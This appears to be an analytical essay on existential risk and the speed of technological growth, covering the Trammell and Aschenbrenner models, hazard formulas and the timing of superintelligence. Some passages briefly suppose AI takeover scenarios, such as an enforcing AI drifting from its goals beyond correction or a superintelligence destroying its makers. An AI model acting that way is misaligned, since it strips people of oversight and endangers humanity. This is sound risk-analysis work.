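In the discussion below *The discount rate is not zero*, someone asked Shulman how an aligned AI could fend off hostile ones 99.9% of the time, and suggested that this danger alone might create a risk of 1 to 5% per century. Shulman replied that a hostile AI is dangerous today because it has so much room to grow. He estimated that the solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every living person. Once aligned systems had filled that room, a single rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and have no special advantage. Countries could prevent war by jointly building and inspecting AI systems to enforce their treaties. Shulman put the remaining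 risk at about one in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as the world being a simulation that someone switches off. They were arguing about whether the future belongs in the leftmost or rightmost column of the table.

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard broke this argument into 18 premises. If all of them were necessary and independent, someone 75% confident in each would have to give the whole argument a probability of 0.56%. At 50% confidence, the figure would be 0.00038%. Bernard offered these numbers only as an illustration, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For example, an AI able to deal with every other danger could probably also stop people from building a hostile AI.

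The figures also answer a broader question than whether the danger will end. Bernard was testing the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable, so the premises include the welfare of animals in the future and the ethics of creating new people. Only five concern whether aligned AI would bring lasting safety:

- It can solve the other existential risks.
- It also removes the risk from misaligned AI.
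- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No malicious person or group ever controls it.
- No unknown danger turns up that it cannot handle.

If each of these is 75% likely and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 24%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is 3%. Neither chance is negligible, but both apply only if humanity has already built an aligned superintelligence.

The premise about staying aligned seems the hardest to support. Every other protection on Shulman's list could fail once and be repaired, but if the system that enforces all the treaties slowly acquired different goals, there might be nobody left who could correct it. Bernard also asks how much freedom people would have to give up for this kind of protection, and whether they would agree to it. Defending against engineered pandemics, for example, might require more surveillance than people in any country would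 tolerate.

### What each side has to believe

Suppose the dangerous period lasts two centuries, with a one-in-six risk in each, and the risk then falls to one in 10,000 per century. Shortening the dangerous period by a century, or removing all the risk from one of its two centuries, would be worth about 1,390 centuries of value, ten times as much as the 10% cut. Speed and safety are interchangeable in this model, so the right choice depends on how much of one people must give up to get the other. A policy of restraint that lengthened the dangerous period from two centuries to three would break even if it lowered the risk per century from about 17% to about 11%.

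How safe humanity would be after the dangerous period makes almost no difference to this comparison, because it affects the value of both routes equally. Someone who expects a later risk of one in 10,000 should prefer the same route as someone who expects one in a million, unless the route itself changes the conditions humanity ends up in. Rushing through the dangerous period might do so, by leaving people with powerful protective technology and institutions too weak to control it.

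The two sides need different explanations of why the danger ends. Supporters of the passage view need one in which further technology ends it within a few centuries. Aligned AI and cheap protection against pathogens would qualify, but settling distant stars would take too long. On this view, a delay is worthwhile only if it improves the odds of getting through the period safely by enough to make up for the extra time in danger.

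The case for a temporary halt depends on people becoming better prepared during it, through growing wisdom or research, and on the halt itself being fairly safe. If wisdom ends the danger, there is little reason to hurry toward new technology, because getting it sooner does not make anyone wiser. If nothing ends the danger, hurrying makes no one safer, while a halt that halved the risk for a century would spare people fifty years' worth of risk.

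## Why might moving faster lower the total risk?

Rising wealth could also end the danger, because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. This idea is central to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, the strongest formal case for the passage view. The paper also makes a simpler argument that does not depend on wealth. If every stage of technology carries some danger per year, spending fewer years at each stage reduces the total danger.

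The paper has changed a good deal since its first draft, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019 and revised in 2020. In that draft's model, a growing population supplies more and more researchers, who work on technology for either consumption or safety. Faster growth makes the world more dangerous at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, each year may be riskier, but fewer risky years pass before people are rich enough to "pivot hard to safety". In *The Risks of Stagnation*, a post introducing a magazine article on the draft, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

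The 2024 paper, co-written with Trammell, uses a different model, in which technology advances on its own and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version escapes Thorstad's criticism that the 2020 draft tied risk to consumption rather than technology. The December 2025 version examines which growth rate minimizes risk. The safest rate is above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all", according to a passage quoted in a business blog post, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

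### Fewer years at each stage

If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year for the 200 years before technology makes the world safe, the total risk is about 18%. Passing through the same stages in 100 years, with the same annual risk, lowers it to about 9.5%.

The benefit of moving faster is less obvious when the danger is still growing. Suppose the first hundred years carry a hazard of 0.1% a year and the next hundred 0.3%, after which the world is safe. The total chance of catastrophe is 33% at normal speed and 18% at double speed. But the faster world reaches the more dangerous stage fifty years earlier. After a century, its cumulative risk is 18%, compared with 9.5% for the slower world. The slower world's cumulative risk does not exceed the faster world's until about year 133.

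Someone would therefore choose the slower path if they cared only about the next hundred years, but the faster one if they cared about the whole future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner pointed out in slides for a January 2025 conference that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. In this model, distant generations benefit from speed, although people usually associate concern for them with caution about technology.

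However, moving faster lowers the total risk only if it also brings forward the technology that ends the danger. Suppose a burst of research starts the 0.3% stage fifty years earlier, but the safe stage still arrives in year 200. Humanity then spends 150 years at the higher hazard instead of 100, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 33% to 39%.

### From time to technology

The 2024 paper generalizes this reasoning. In its model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which stands for everything people know how to do, both dangerous (such as engineering a pathogen) and protective (such as detecting one and making a vaccine). The hazard rate is always above zero and may rise or fall as A increases. A never decreases, and it eventually passes every level.

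Cumulative risk is normally a sum over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn it into a sum over levels of technology. Let p(A) be the pace of progress at level A, meaning the amount by which technology advances per year. A small step dA then takes dA/p(A) years, and the hazard during those years is δ(A). The risk from that step is the hazard multiplied by the time, so the total is

H = ∫ δ(A)/p(A) dA

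from today's level upward. Every level appears in this sum exactly once, whether humanity reaches it this century or next. Because the pace is in the denominator, doubling it over some range of technology halves the risk from that range. It does not matter whether the hazard is rising or falling there.

If H is finite, any acceleration lowers it and makes humanity's survival more likely. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and speeding up for a while doesn't change that, because it removes only a finite amount from H.

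A permanent acceleration can lower the total risk further. Suppose technology is at level 1 today and the annual hazard is 0.1% divided by the level of technology. If technology rises by one level per century, the hazard keeps falling, but so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology instead rises with the square of time, reaching level 4 after one century and level 9 after two, the cumulative risk approaches 0.1 and the chance of surviving forever is about 90%.

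The argument is aimed at people who think the present danger is high. Slowing down makes survival less likely if the danger eventually ends and its level depends only on technology, and it cannot save humanity if the danger never ends.

But slowing down could give civilization much more time. A world that stopped at a hazard of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that grew into a permanent hazard of 1% a year would then last only about a hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain. For anyone unsure whether the danger will end, moving faster is therefore a gamble. It improves the chance of an extremely long future but may shorten civilization's life by thousands of years if no such future is possible. Someone who gives little weight to the very distant future could reasonably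 reject that gamble.

### Why stagnation is fatal

A permanent halt is fatal in the long run, even at a level of technology much safer than today's, because the hazard stays above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization of the past century again. If each replay carried the one-in-a-hundred risk that Ord assigns to the twentieth century, a hundred replays would carry a combined risk of about 63%.

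One objection to the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, when it was discussed on the EA Forum was that the hazard would fall almost to zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technology. How far the hazard would fall depends on how much of it comes from things that already exist. Ord's estimates for nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.3% per century. A world that faced only those dangers, at that constant rate, would have an even chance of lasting another 23,000 years.

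Stagnation is still fatal on that estimate, but after a very long time. The argument is decisive against stopping technology forever but much weaker against a pause of a few decades, which adds only a few decades of exposure to whatever hazard remains.

### A planner who can buy safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if progress has made the world more dangerous up to now, anyone who speeds it up for the sake of survival is relying on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They therefore add to their model a planner who can trade consumption for safety.

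The level of technology A now measures how much people could consume. The planner lets them consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k sets the overall scale. The exponent α describes how quickly new technology raises the hazard if the planner does nothing, and β describes how strongly sacrifices lower it. In the paper's simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the fraction consumed cuts it to a quarter.

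In the model, β must be larger than α. If technology doubles and people put the whole gain into safety, keeping consumption the same, the fraction x halves, and with the simulation's values so does the hazard. If β were no larger than α, even this would not reduce the danger, and the only way to lower it would be to keep cutting consumption toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as destroying civilization by other means. β must also be above 1, so that each further sacrifice for safety achieves less than the one before.

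The planner wants people to be well off for as long as they survive, but discounts the future (by 2% a year in the simulation) and has no special concern for distant generations. How much sacrifice the planner accepts depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the benefit of one more unit is divided by 2^γ. In the simulation γ is 1.5, so the benefit falls to about a third of what it was.

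While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them and their future is worth relatively little, so the planner lets them consume everything and the hazard rises with technology. Later, people have so much that extra consumption adds little, while a catastrophe would cost them a very good life. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is the existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists have described a similar curve for pollution.

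Whether the hazard falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite depends on γ. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the benefit of raising consumption by 1% must equal the harm from the extra risk, which gives

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V

where V is the value of civilization's future to the planner. The hazard is therefore C^(1−γ) divided by βV, and there are three cases:

- If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how well off people can be, however much they consume. V levels off while C keeps growing, so the hazard falls exponentially toward zero. Cumulative risk is finite, and humanity may survive.
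- If γ is exactly 1, V grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. That is too slow, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as the benefit of consumption does. The hazard settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is again certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from the macroeconomics literature. This supports their optimism, but economists have measured γ among people about as rich as those alive today, and the model requires γ to stay above 1 when people are hundreds of times richer.

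The link between wealth and safety depends on this way of valuing consumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI company in which each unit of service to customers is worth the same at every date. Under its main assumptions, the share of computing power for safety research falls over time relative to the share for customers. The paper attributes the difference from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result partly to the constant value of services and partly to the danger in its model ending after a limited period.

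With a planner, acceleration lowers the total risk in another way. If people expect faster growth later, they value their future more now, so the planner has a reason to protect it more carefully before the growth happens.

If technology grows very slowly, catastrophe can be as certain as if it didn't grow at all. With the simulation's values, the long-run hazard is inversely proportional to the fifth root of technology, so technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. Steady exponential growth meets this condition. If technology grew only with the fourth power of time, the world would keep getting safer, but catastrophe would still be certain eventually.

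The curve does not depend on this exact formula for the hazard. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider safety measures that work as independent backups, each of which cuts the chance of an accident by the same proportion. The hazard again rises and then falls, and it eventually falls faster than in the main model. They also correct an unrealistic feature of the main model, where the planner spends nothing on safety while the hazard is rising. If the first small sacrifices are effective enough, safety spending rises along with the hazard for a time, which is closer to the history of the past century.

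### What the simulation shows

The simulation begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. Technology grows by 2% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match a figure from the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. With these settings, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on.

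They then suppose that technology advances ten years overnight, an increase of about 22%. Humanity skips a decade in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.12% a year. Cumulative risk falls by 0.011, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. The table compares this with other changes in pace, calculated from the same model.

| Change, starting now | Effect on the 65% chance of survival |
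|---|---|
| Technology leaps forward ten years | about +0.7 percentage points |
| All technology stands still for ten years, then growth resumes | about −0.6 points |
| Growth is 2.2% a year instead of 2%, permanently | at least +2.6 points |
| Growth is 4% a year instead of 2%, permanently | at least +16 points |

The last two effects are minimums because they leave out the extra care people would take in a richer future. Even without that care, a permanent increase in the growth rate lowers the total risk far more than a one-time leap, because it shortens every later stage of the dangerous period.

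Moving faster could shorten many later stages. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now at just under 0.2% a year, and in the long run it falls by only 0.4% of its value each year. Solving the model with the paper's settings shows that about two thirds of the remaining risk comes more than a century from now. The hazard takes almost seven centuries to fall to 0.01% a year. In this simulation, the 35% chance of catastrophe therefore builds up over a time of perils lasting many generations.

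Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the present hazard from outside the model and chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see, so none of these numbers is a forecast.

### Growth is not a substitute for regulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer partly because it brings severe regulation sooner. By year 400 of the simulation, the planner allows people to consume only about a fortieth of what technology could provide, though that is still over sixteen times what they consume today.

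Under some other assumptions about the hazard, the planner eventually stops all growth in consumption. The planner can then strictly limit the use of technology and still prefer to develop it quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper does not support opposition to all heavy restrictions, a position that readers might find in the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

2PM goes further than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. It concludes that caution belongs in "steering and reinforcement, not in braking" and that slower progress is safer only under very narrow conditions. But the paper finds that the effect of speed is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing technology rather than from having it. It also gives an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and faster technological progress makes survival impossible.

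Their result covers only an acceleration of everything together. It does not apply to a subsidy for a dangerous technology that nobody would otherwise have invented, or to a subsidy that brings forward dangerous inventions without the protective ones that would have accompanied them. Nor does it apply to speeding up AI alone.

The assumption that the planner chooses well is harder to accept. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh explained why real governments and companies probably spend too little on survival. A country that reduces the risk pays the full cost, but the benefit goes to the whole world and to future people who cannot vote or pay for it. Companies profit from powerful technology, while much of the benefit of their safety work goes to others. Leigh thinks survival depends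 on what kind of growth takes place and how people govern it.

An appendix to the 2024 paper gives some idea of how large the shortfall might be. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimated that spending $400 billion over a decade would lower that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β would then have to be at least 87 instead of 2, which means safety is very cheap. At that value, the model's planner would already give up roughly 3% of the world's consumption for safety, or more than $2 trillion a year. Ord put actual spending aimed at existential risk at about $100 million in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is much too low for their purposes because it leaves out the cost of regulations and spending with several aims. But the true figure would have to be over 20,000 times as large to match the planner's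 budget.

If people are already rich enough to want much more safety but do not buy it, more wealth may not be what they most need. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Policy does not have to be optimal today for growth to speed up safety efforts, but it has to move toward the optimum eventually.

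Growth and patience both make the model's planner more careful, and patience is one of the virtues Ord hopes humanity will acquire. The paper emphasizes that their effects can be similar in size, but with the simulation's values, patience has the larger effect in the long run. Raising the level of technology by 1% lowers the later hazard by about 0.2%, while reducing the planner's discount rate by 1% of its value lowers it by about 0.8%. Growth would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3. The model that best supports speed therefore also gives some support to Ord's emphasis on wisdom.

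### How much is speed worth?

The ten-year leap multiplies humanity's chance of survival by about 1.011. Reducing the risk from AI from Ord's estimate of 10% to 9% would have the same effect, because it would raise the chance of avoiding that catastrophe from 90% to 91%. Gaining a decade of progress in every field at once, with no danger from the leap itself, is therefore worth as much as cutting the risk from a single technology by a tenth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's advice is compatible with this, since they recommend supporting both technological progress in general and well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow it.

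The value of the leap also depends on assuming that today's technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year, or about 10% per century. If the only dangers already present were those Ord puts at 0.3% per century, skipping ten years would raise the 65% chance of survival by about 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.7. If all of his estimated risk from engineered pandemics were also already present, the gain would be about 0.2 points.

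## When does moving faster raise the total risk?

Moving faster shortens exposure to dangers that already exist, but most of the danger in Ord's estimates comes from technologies that nobody has finished building. Suppose ten such technologies lie ahead, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe when first used. The chance of surviving all ten is about 82%, whether they arrive within a decade or over a thousand years. That chance falls to about 74% if moving faster leaves less time for testing and raises each risk to 3%, and it rises to about 90% if moving more slowly lowers each risk to 1%.

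In the EA Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter compared choosing a pace to choosing whether to walk or run through rain. Runners stay drier because the rain has less time to fall on them, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, runners would hit as many as walkers do. Someone defending the draft conceded in reply that the hazard also depends on experiments under way at the time, which the model left out, but guessed that existing weapons and an unstable climate cause most of the danger at any given moment. If the hazard were 1% per century, halting growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

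*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a 2020 EA Forum post, raised the question of how the draft's results would change if risk depended on how fast technology was changing. It also cautioned that ideas do no direct damage until someone uses them. The 2024 paper answers the question with a second formula for the hazard rate.

### How strongly the hazard responds to the pace

Leaving aside the planner's safety measures for now, the formula is

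δ = k × A^α × p^ζ

where A and p are again the level of technology and its yearly advance, and ζ (zeta) describes how strongly the hazard responds to that pace. Doubling the pace multiplies the annual hazard by 2^ζ, but it also halves the time spent at each level. The risk from each step is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The table applies this to the ten technologies with a 2% risk each.

| ζ | Annual hazard when the pace doubles | Risk from each step | Chance of surviving all ten |
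|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halved | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high | 87% |
| 1 | doubled | unchanged | 82% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 1.4 times as high | 75% |
| 2 | four times as high | doubled | 67% |

If policy does not respond, moving faster lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. A value of 0 gives the pure state risk of the last section, and a value of 1 gives Jones's Russian roulette model. If doubling the pace raised the risk of each technology from 2% to 3%, ζ would be about 1.6.

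Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ. It could exceed 1 if the same number of inspectors had to check twice as many projects, or if companies introduced a second technology before anyone had learned from accidents with the first. It could fall below 1 if technologies that arrived together each protected people from the dangers of the others.

If all of the danger comes from introducing new technology, the safest course is to stop completely. A world that halts after the third of the ten technologies has a 94% chance of survival, and that chance never falls further. Stopping is safest even when ζ is below 1 and moving fast is safer than moving slowly. With ζ at 0.5, a world that slows to a quarter of the original pace still introduces all ten technologies, and its chance of surviving them falls from 82% to 67%. Stopping before the first removes the risk entirely.

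Any lasting state risk makes a permanent halt fatal again in the long run. In a passage that 2PM quotes, the 2025 version adds that the safest growth rate can be finite if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each increase in the pace adds more hazard than the one before. In the formula above, that requires ζ to be above 1. Suppose ζ is 2, the ten technologies normally arrive one per decade, and the world is safe after the last of them. The safest pace is then about 70% of the normal one if the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and about 2.2 times the normal one if it is 1% a year.

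### A planner who responds to the danger

In the full model, the planner can again give up consumption for safety. If faster progress makes the world more dangerous, the planner buys more protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration then lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β again measures how well sacrifices work, and γ how fast extra consumption loses value. With the simulation's values of 2 and 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. If ζ is 2, for example, doubling the pace doubles the risk from each step when nobody responds, but the planner's extra care turns this into a cut of about a third.

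The model rarely reaches a threshold that high. For people to survive without giving up nearly all their consumption, β must be larger than α + ζ. With β at 2 and α no lower than −1, ζ must therefore be below 3. So speeding up helps in nearly every case where the planner can make the world safe at all.

A higher γ lowers the threshold, even though a γ above 1 made long-term survival possible in the last section. At a γ of 3, the threshold is only 2. When γ is high, each further cut in consumption hurts people more, so the planner adds less protection when the pace rises.

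The higher threshold applies only once the planner starts making sacrifices. Before that, nobody is responding to the danger, and the threshold is still 1. In the simulation, the planner starts about 25 years from now. On that timetable, a burst of progress today would raise the total risk if ζ is above 1.

The result also depends on how safety measures work. The formula assumes that the same safety spending protects against every experiment under way at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which reduces the danger by the same proportion whether there is one laboratory or twenty. Running the experiments together then saves money, because people pay for the monitoring over a shorter period. But other measures, such as protective equipment, must be bought for each laboratory, so running twice as many laboratories at once means buying twice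 as much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for brief accelerations leaves out a complication. A longer period of faster growth can make the future less valuable to the planner, because the extra danger comes immediately and the extra consumption comes later, so the planner has less reason to protect that future. In the Russian roulette model, if γ is above 1, the planner eventually prefers to stop developing technology. They therefore conclude only that a good policy response can widen the conditions under which speed is safe.

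### Safety that improves with the calendar

So far, safety measures have kept up with technology because the planner adjusts them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, which the last section mentioned, safety improves on a fixed schedule instead. The hazard rate is

δ = A/(1 + t)²

where t is time. More technology always means more danger. The division by (1 + t)² represents policies and tools that become more effective as time passes.

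If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5). Over all time the hazard adds up to 2, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls only as (1 + t)^(−0.5). The total then grows without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. The chance of surviving to time 99 is 17% in the slower world and about one in 66 million in the faster one.

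A halt is safer than either. If technology stays at its starting level of 1, cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of surviving forever is about 37%. Survival is possible under stagnation here because the hazard falls even without new technology.

Technology can still grow in this example, but it must grow more slowly than in direct proportion to time. The limit is higher if safety improves faster. If the hazard were divided by the cube of (1 + t) instead of the square, humanity could survive any growth slower than the square of time.

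Some kinds of safety probably depend on how many years pass. Observing how a new system behaves over a decade takes a decade, rival governments may need decades to learn to trust each other's inspectors, and the wisdom Ord hopes for may take generations. Other kinds depend on technology, such as cheap devices for detecting pathogens, and a faster pace brings these forward too. The counterexample therefore describes one extreme, and the perfectly balanced acceleration of the last section describes the other.

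### How long to wait

A different problem arises when one dangerous technology would also protect people from all other dangers. Suppose superintelligence would end them if its introduction went well and destroy humanity if it went badly. Waiting gives researchers time to make the introduction safer, but the other dangers continue in the meantime.

Let r be the chance that the introduction goes badly, c the proportion by which research reduces r each year, and b the background hazard per year. Another year of waiting raises the chance of a good introduction, 1 − r, by about c × r. It also costs humanity a fraction b of its chance of surviving until then. The best moment to stop waiting is when the proportional gain equals the loss:

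c × r/(1 − r) = b, or r = b/(b + c)

Suppose the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by 5% of its value each year. The table shows how long it is best to wait for several background hazards. Introducing the technology immediately would give an 80% chance of success in every row.

| Background hazard per year | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.06% | about 116 years | 99.6% |
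| 0.1% | 2% | about 46 years | 94% |
| 0.5% | 9% | about 16 years | 84% |
| 1% | 17% | under 4 years | just over 80% |
| 1.25% | 20% | none | 80% |

Misjudging the background hazard in either direction lowers the chance of success. Waiting 46 years when the hazard is really 1% a year gives only a 62% chance. Waiting only four years when the hazard is really 0.1% a year gives 83% instead of a possible 94%.

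The risk at which people should stop waiting depends on how fast research reduces it, not on how dangerous the technology is at the start. With a background hazard of 0.1%, a technology that began with a 50% risk would need about 65 years of research instead of 46, but people should still use it once the risk had fallen to 2%. If research cut the risk by only 1% of its value each year, they should use it once the risk had fallen to 9%. If research made no progress, waiting would be pointless.

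*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* examines the same trade-off with different assumptions. By its rough guesses, a superintelligence built in 2022, when the paper appeared, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take around fifty years. Natural dangers, nuclear war, climate change and similar state risks together add about 0.003% a year by Ord's estimates, about 1/300 of what a year of research would remove. If these were the only other dangers, the paper argues, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

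The paper does not recommend so long a delay, because other new technologies could arrive in the meantime. Spread evenly over a century, their combined risk of about 8% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, far less than a year of research is assumed to remove. But the danger might come all at once. If a delay meant facing Ord's one-in-thirty risk from engineered pandemics without the help of superintelligence, it would take more than three years of research to offset that risk. The paper also expects research to become less productive, so that at some point another year of it would remove less risk than the other technologies added.

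The case for a long wait therefore depends heavily on a low background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1% a year is more than thirty times the state risk in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. Using their figure in the illustration shortens the best wait from 116 years to 46.

An argument from astronomy suggests that the background hazard could be higher still. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book, attributes it to Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have found no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so at least one step on the way from a lifeless star to such a civilization must be extremely hard. If this obstacle, known as the Great Filter, lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a hostile superintelligence that colonizes space, since astronomers could detect that as easily as a civilization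 of its makers. In that case, some other danger, perhaps one that arrives before superintelligence, would have to be much worse than people think.

Readers of the guide pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread into space. One reader also thought the known dangers were far too small to stop nearly every civilization, which makes it more likely that the hard step, such as the origin of life, is already behind us. The argument is a reason to be less certain about the background hazard, but a weak reason to hurry.

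The formula also suggests why governments might move too soon. A government that sees a 1% annual chance of being destroyed by its enemies may use that number for b, even if the annual hazard to humanity is only 0.1%. It would then accept a 17% risk from superintelligence, when 2% would be right for humanity. Safety research could backfire if a published method that cut the risk from 25% to 15% led the government to go ahead immediately instead of waiting for further improvements.

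Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up, although standard investment theory predicts that they would wait under such uncertainty. Bostrom (2026) finds that people who count only the interests of those already alive should often accept much higher risks than these.

### When policy fails

The last section gave several reasons to think governments spend too little on survival. How much this matters depends on how long the underspending lasts. Suppose the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation never acts, so that the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and rises in proportion to technology forever. Catastrophe is then certain eventually at any steady growth rate, including zero. But the chance of surviving the next century is 90% if technology stands still, 73% if it grows by 2% a year, and 26% if it grows by 4%. If technology stands still,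 the world lasts a thousand years on average.

If governments fail only temporarily to control the hazard, faster growth can raise or lower the total risk, depending on whether they eventually act on a fixed date or in response to technology and wealth. Suppose the hazard rises in the same way until they adopt rules that make the world safe. If they do this in fifty years regardless of growth, the total risk is about 8% with 2% growth and 15% with 4% growth. If they instead act when technology reaches the level it would reach in fifty years at 2% growth, the risk with 2% growth is still about 8%, but with 4% growth they act after 25 years and the risk is only about 4%.

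In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected that fear of rivals leads countries to build dangerous technology however rich their people are. A planner acting for the whole world would have no use for nuclear weapons, for example, because there would be nobody to deter. But the United States built tens of thousands of warheads when it was already one of the richest countries in the world. Wealth may make people value their safety more, but if each government thinks safety requires staying ahead of the others, governments will spend more on weapons as they get richer.

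In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and that current efforts fall short of what the danger requires. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between AI companies. In the model, giving each company more resources always speeds the arrival of AI as capable as people, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market.

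A slowdown is also a policy, so policy failure does not automatically favor slowing down. Governments that cannot agree to make a dangerous technology safe may find it just as hard to agree to delay it. The possibility of policy failure is more damaging to the claim that growth will lead to safety by itself. The planner's response raised the threshold for ζ from 1 to 5, and without that response, the effect of speed depends entirely on how the dangers behave.

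### Does growth favor unsafe AI?

Economic growth may also speed up some kinds of research more than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, raised this concern in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI designed to have goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky thought growth was good in most circumstances but suspected that it was harmful if humanity's future depended on a race between friendly and unfriendly AI.

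He expected friendly AI to require a chain of mathematical insights, each dependent on the last. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to assemble from separate pieces, so many people could work on it at once. It would also gain more from computing power. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of divisible work, while friendly AI takes twenty one-year steps that researchers must complete in order. With 25 researchers, unfriendly AI takes forty years, and friendly AI can arrive first. With 100 researchers, unfriendly AI takes ten years, but friendly AI still takes twenty.

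Yudkowsky argued that a richer world would give more money to AI research in general as well as to safety research, and that most AI research pushed toward unfriendly AI. Faster growth would also bring technology for enhancing human intelligence sooner, but it would bring unfriendly AI sooner too. He was asking whether a well-meaning person should avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He did not recommend deliberately slowing it, which he thought would have little effect and might be risky.

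The researcher Katja Grace replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should have the opposite effect on work that people must do one step at a time. She argues that if the population stays about the same, growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and a self-driving car has more hours to think, and can complete steps that would otherwise pass to a successor who has to learn from scratch.

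Which of them is right depends on where the growth comes from. Grace's argument works if growth makes individual researchers more productive, while Yudkowsky's works if growth mainly pays for more researchers and computers. In the example above, doubling everyone's productivity would halve the time to both kinds of AI and leave their order unchanged.

The part of Yudkowsky's argument about computing power has the most support. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thought faster progress in hardware was probably bad, because abundant computing power lets people build advanced AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It also gives small projects a better chance, and these may pay less attention to safety. But this is a concern about hardware in particular, and an economy can grow in many other ways.

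One commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* thought its argument relied on a long list of claims, none more than 50% likely, and gave them less than a 1% chance of all being true. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough supposedly necessary steps, and that a skeptic could have done this to the moon landings beforehand. This is a fair warning about the method, but it does not show that his own claims are likely.

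Other commenters doubted that slow growth would leave the rest of society unchanged. A cold war between the United States and China could slow growth while speeding up research with military uses. In a stagnant economy, people might become more willing to take risks with new technology and less willing to fund those who urge caution. One commenter suggested that high growth with peace would be much safer than low growth with war. These effects could easily be larger than any difference in how well researchers can divide up their work.

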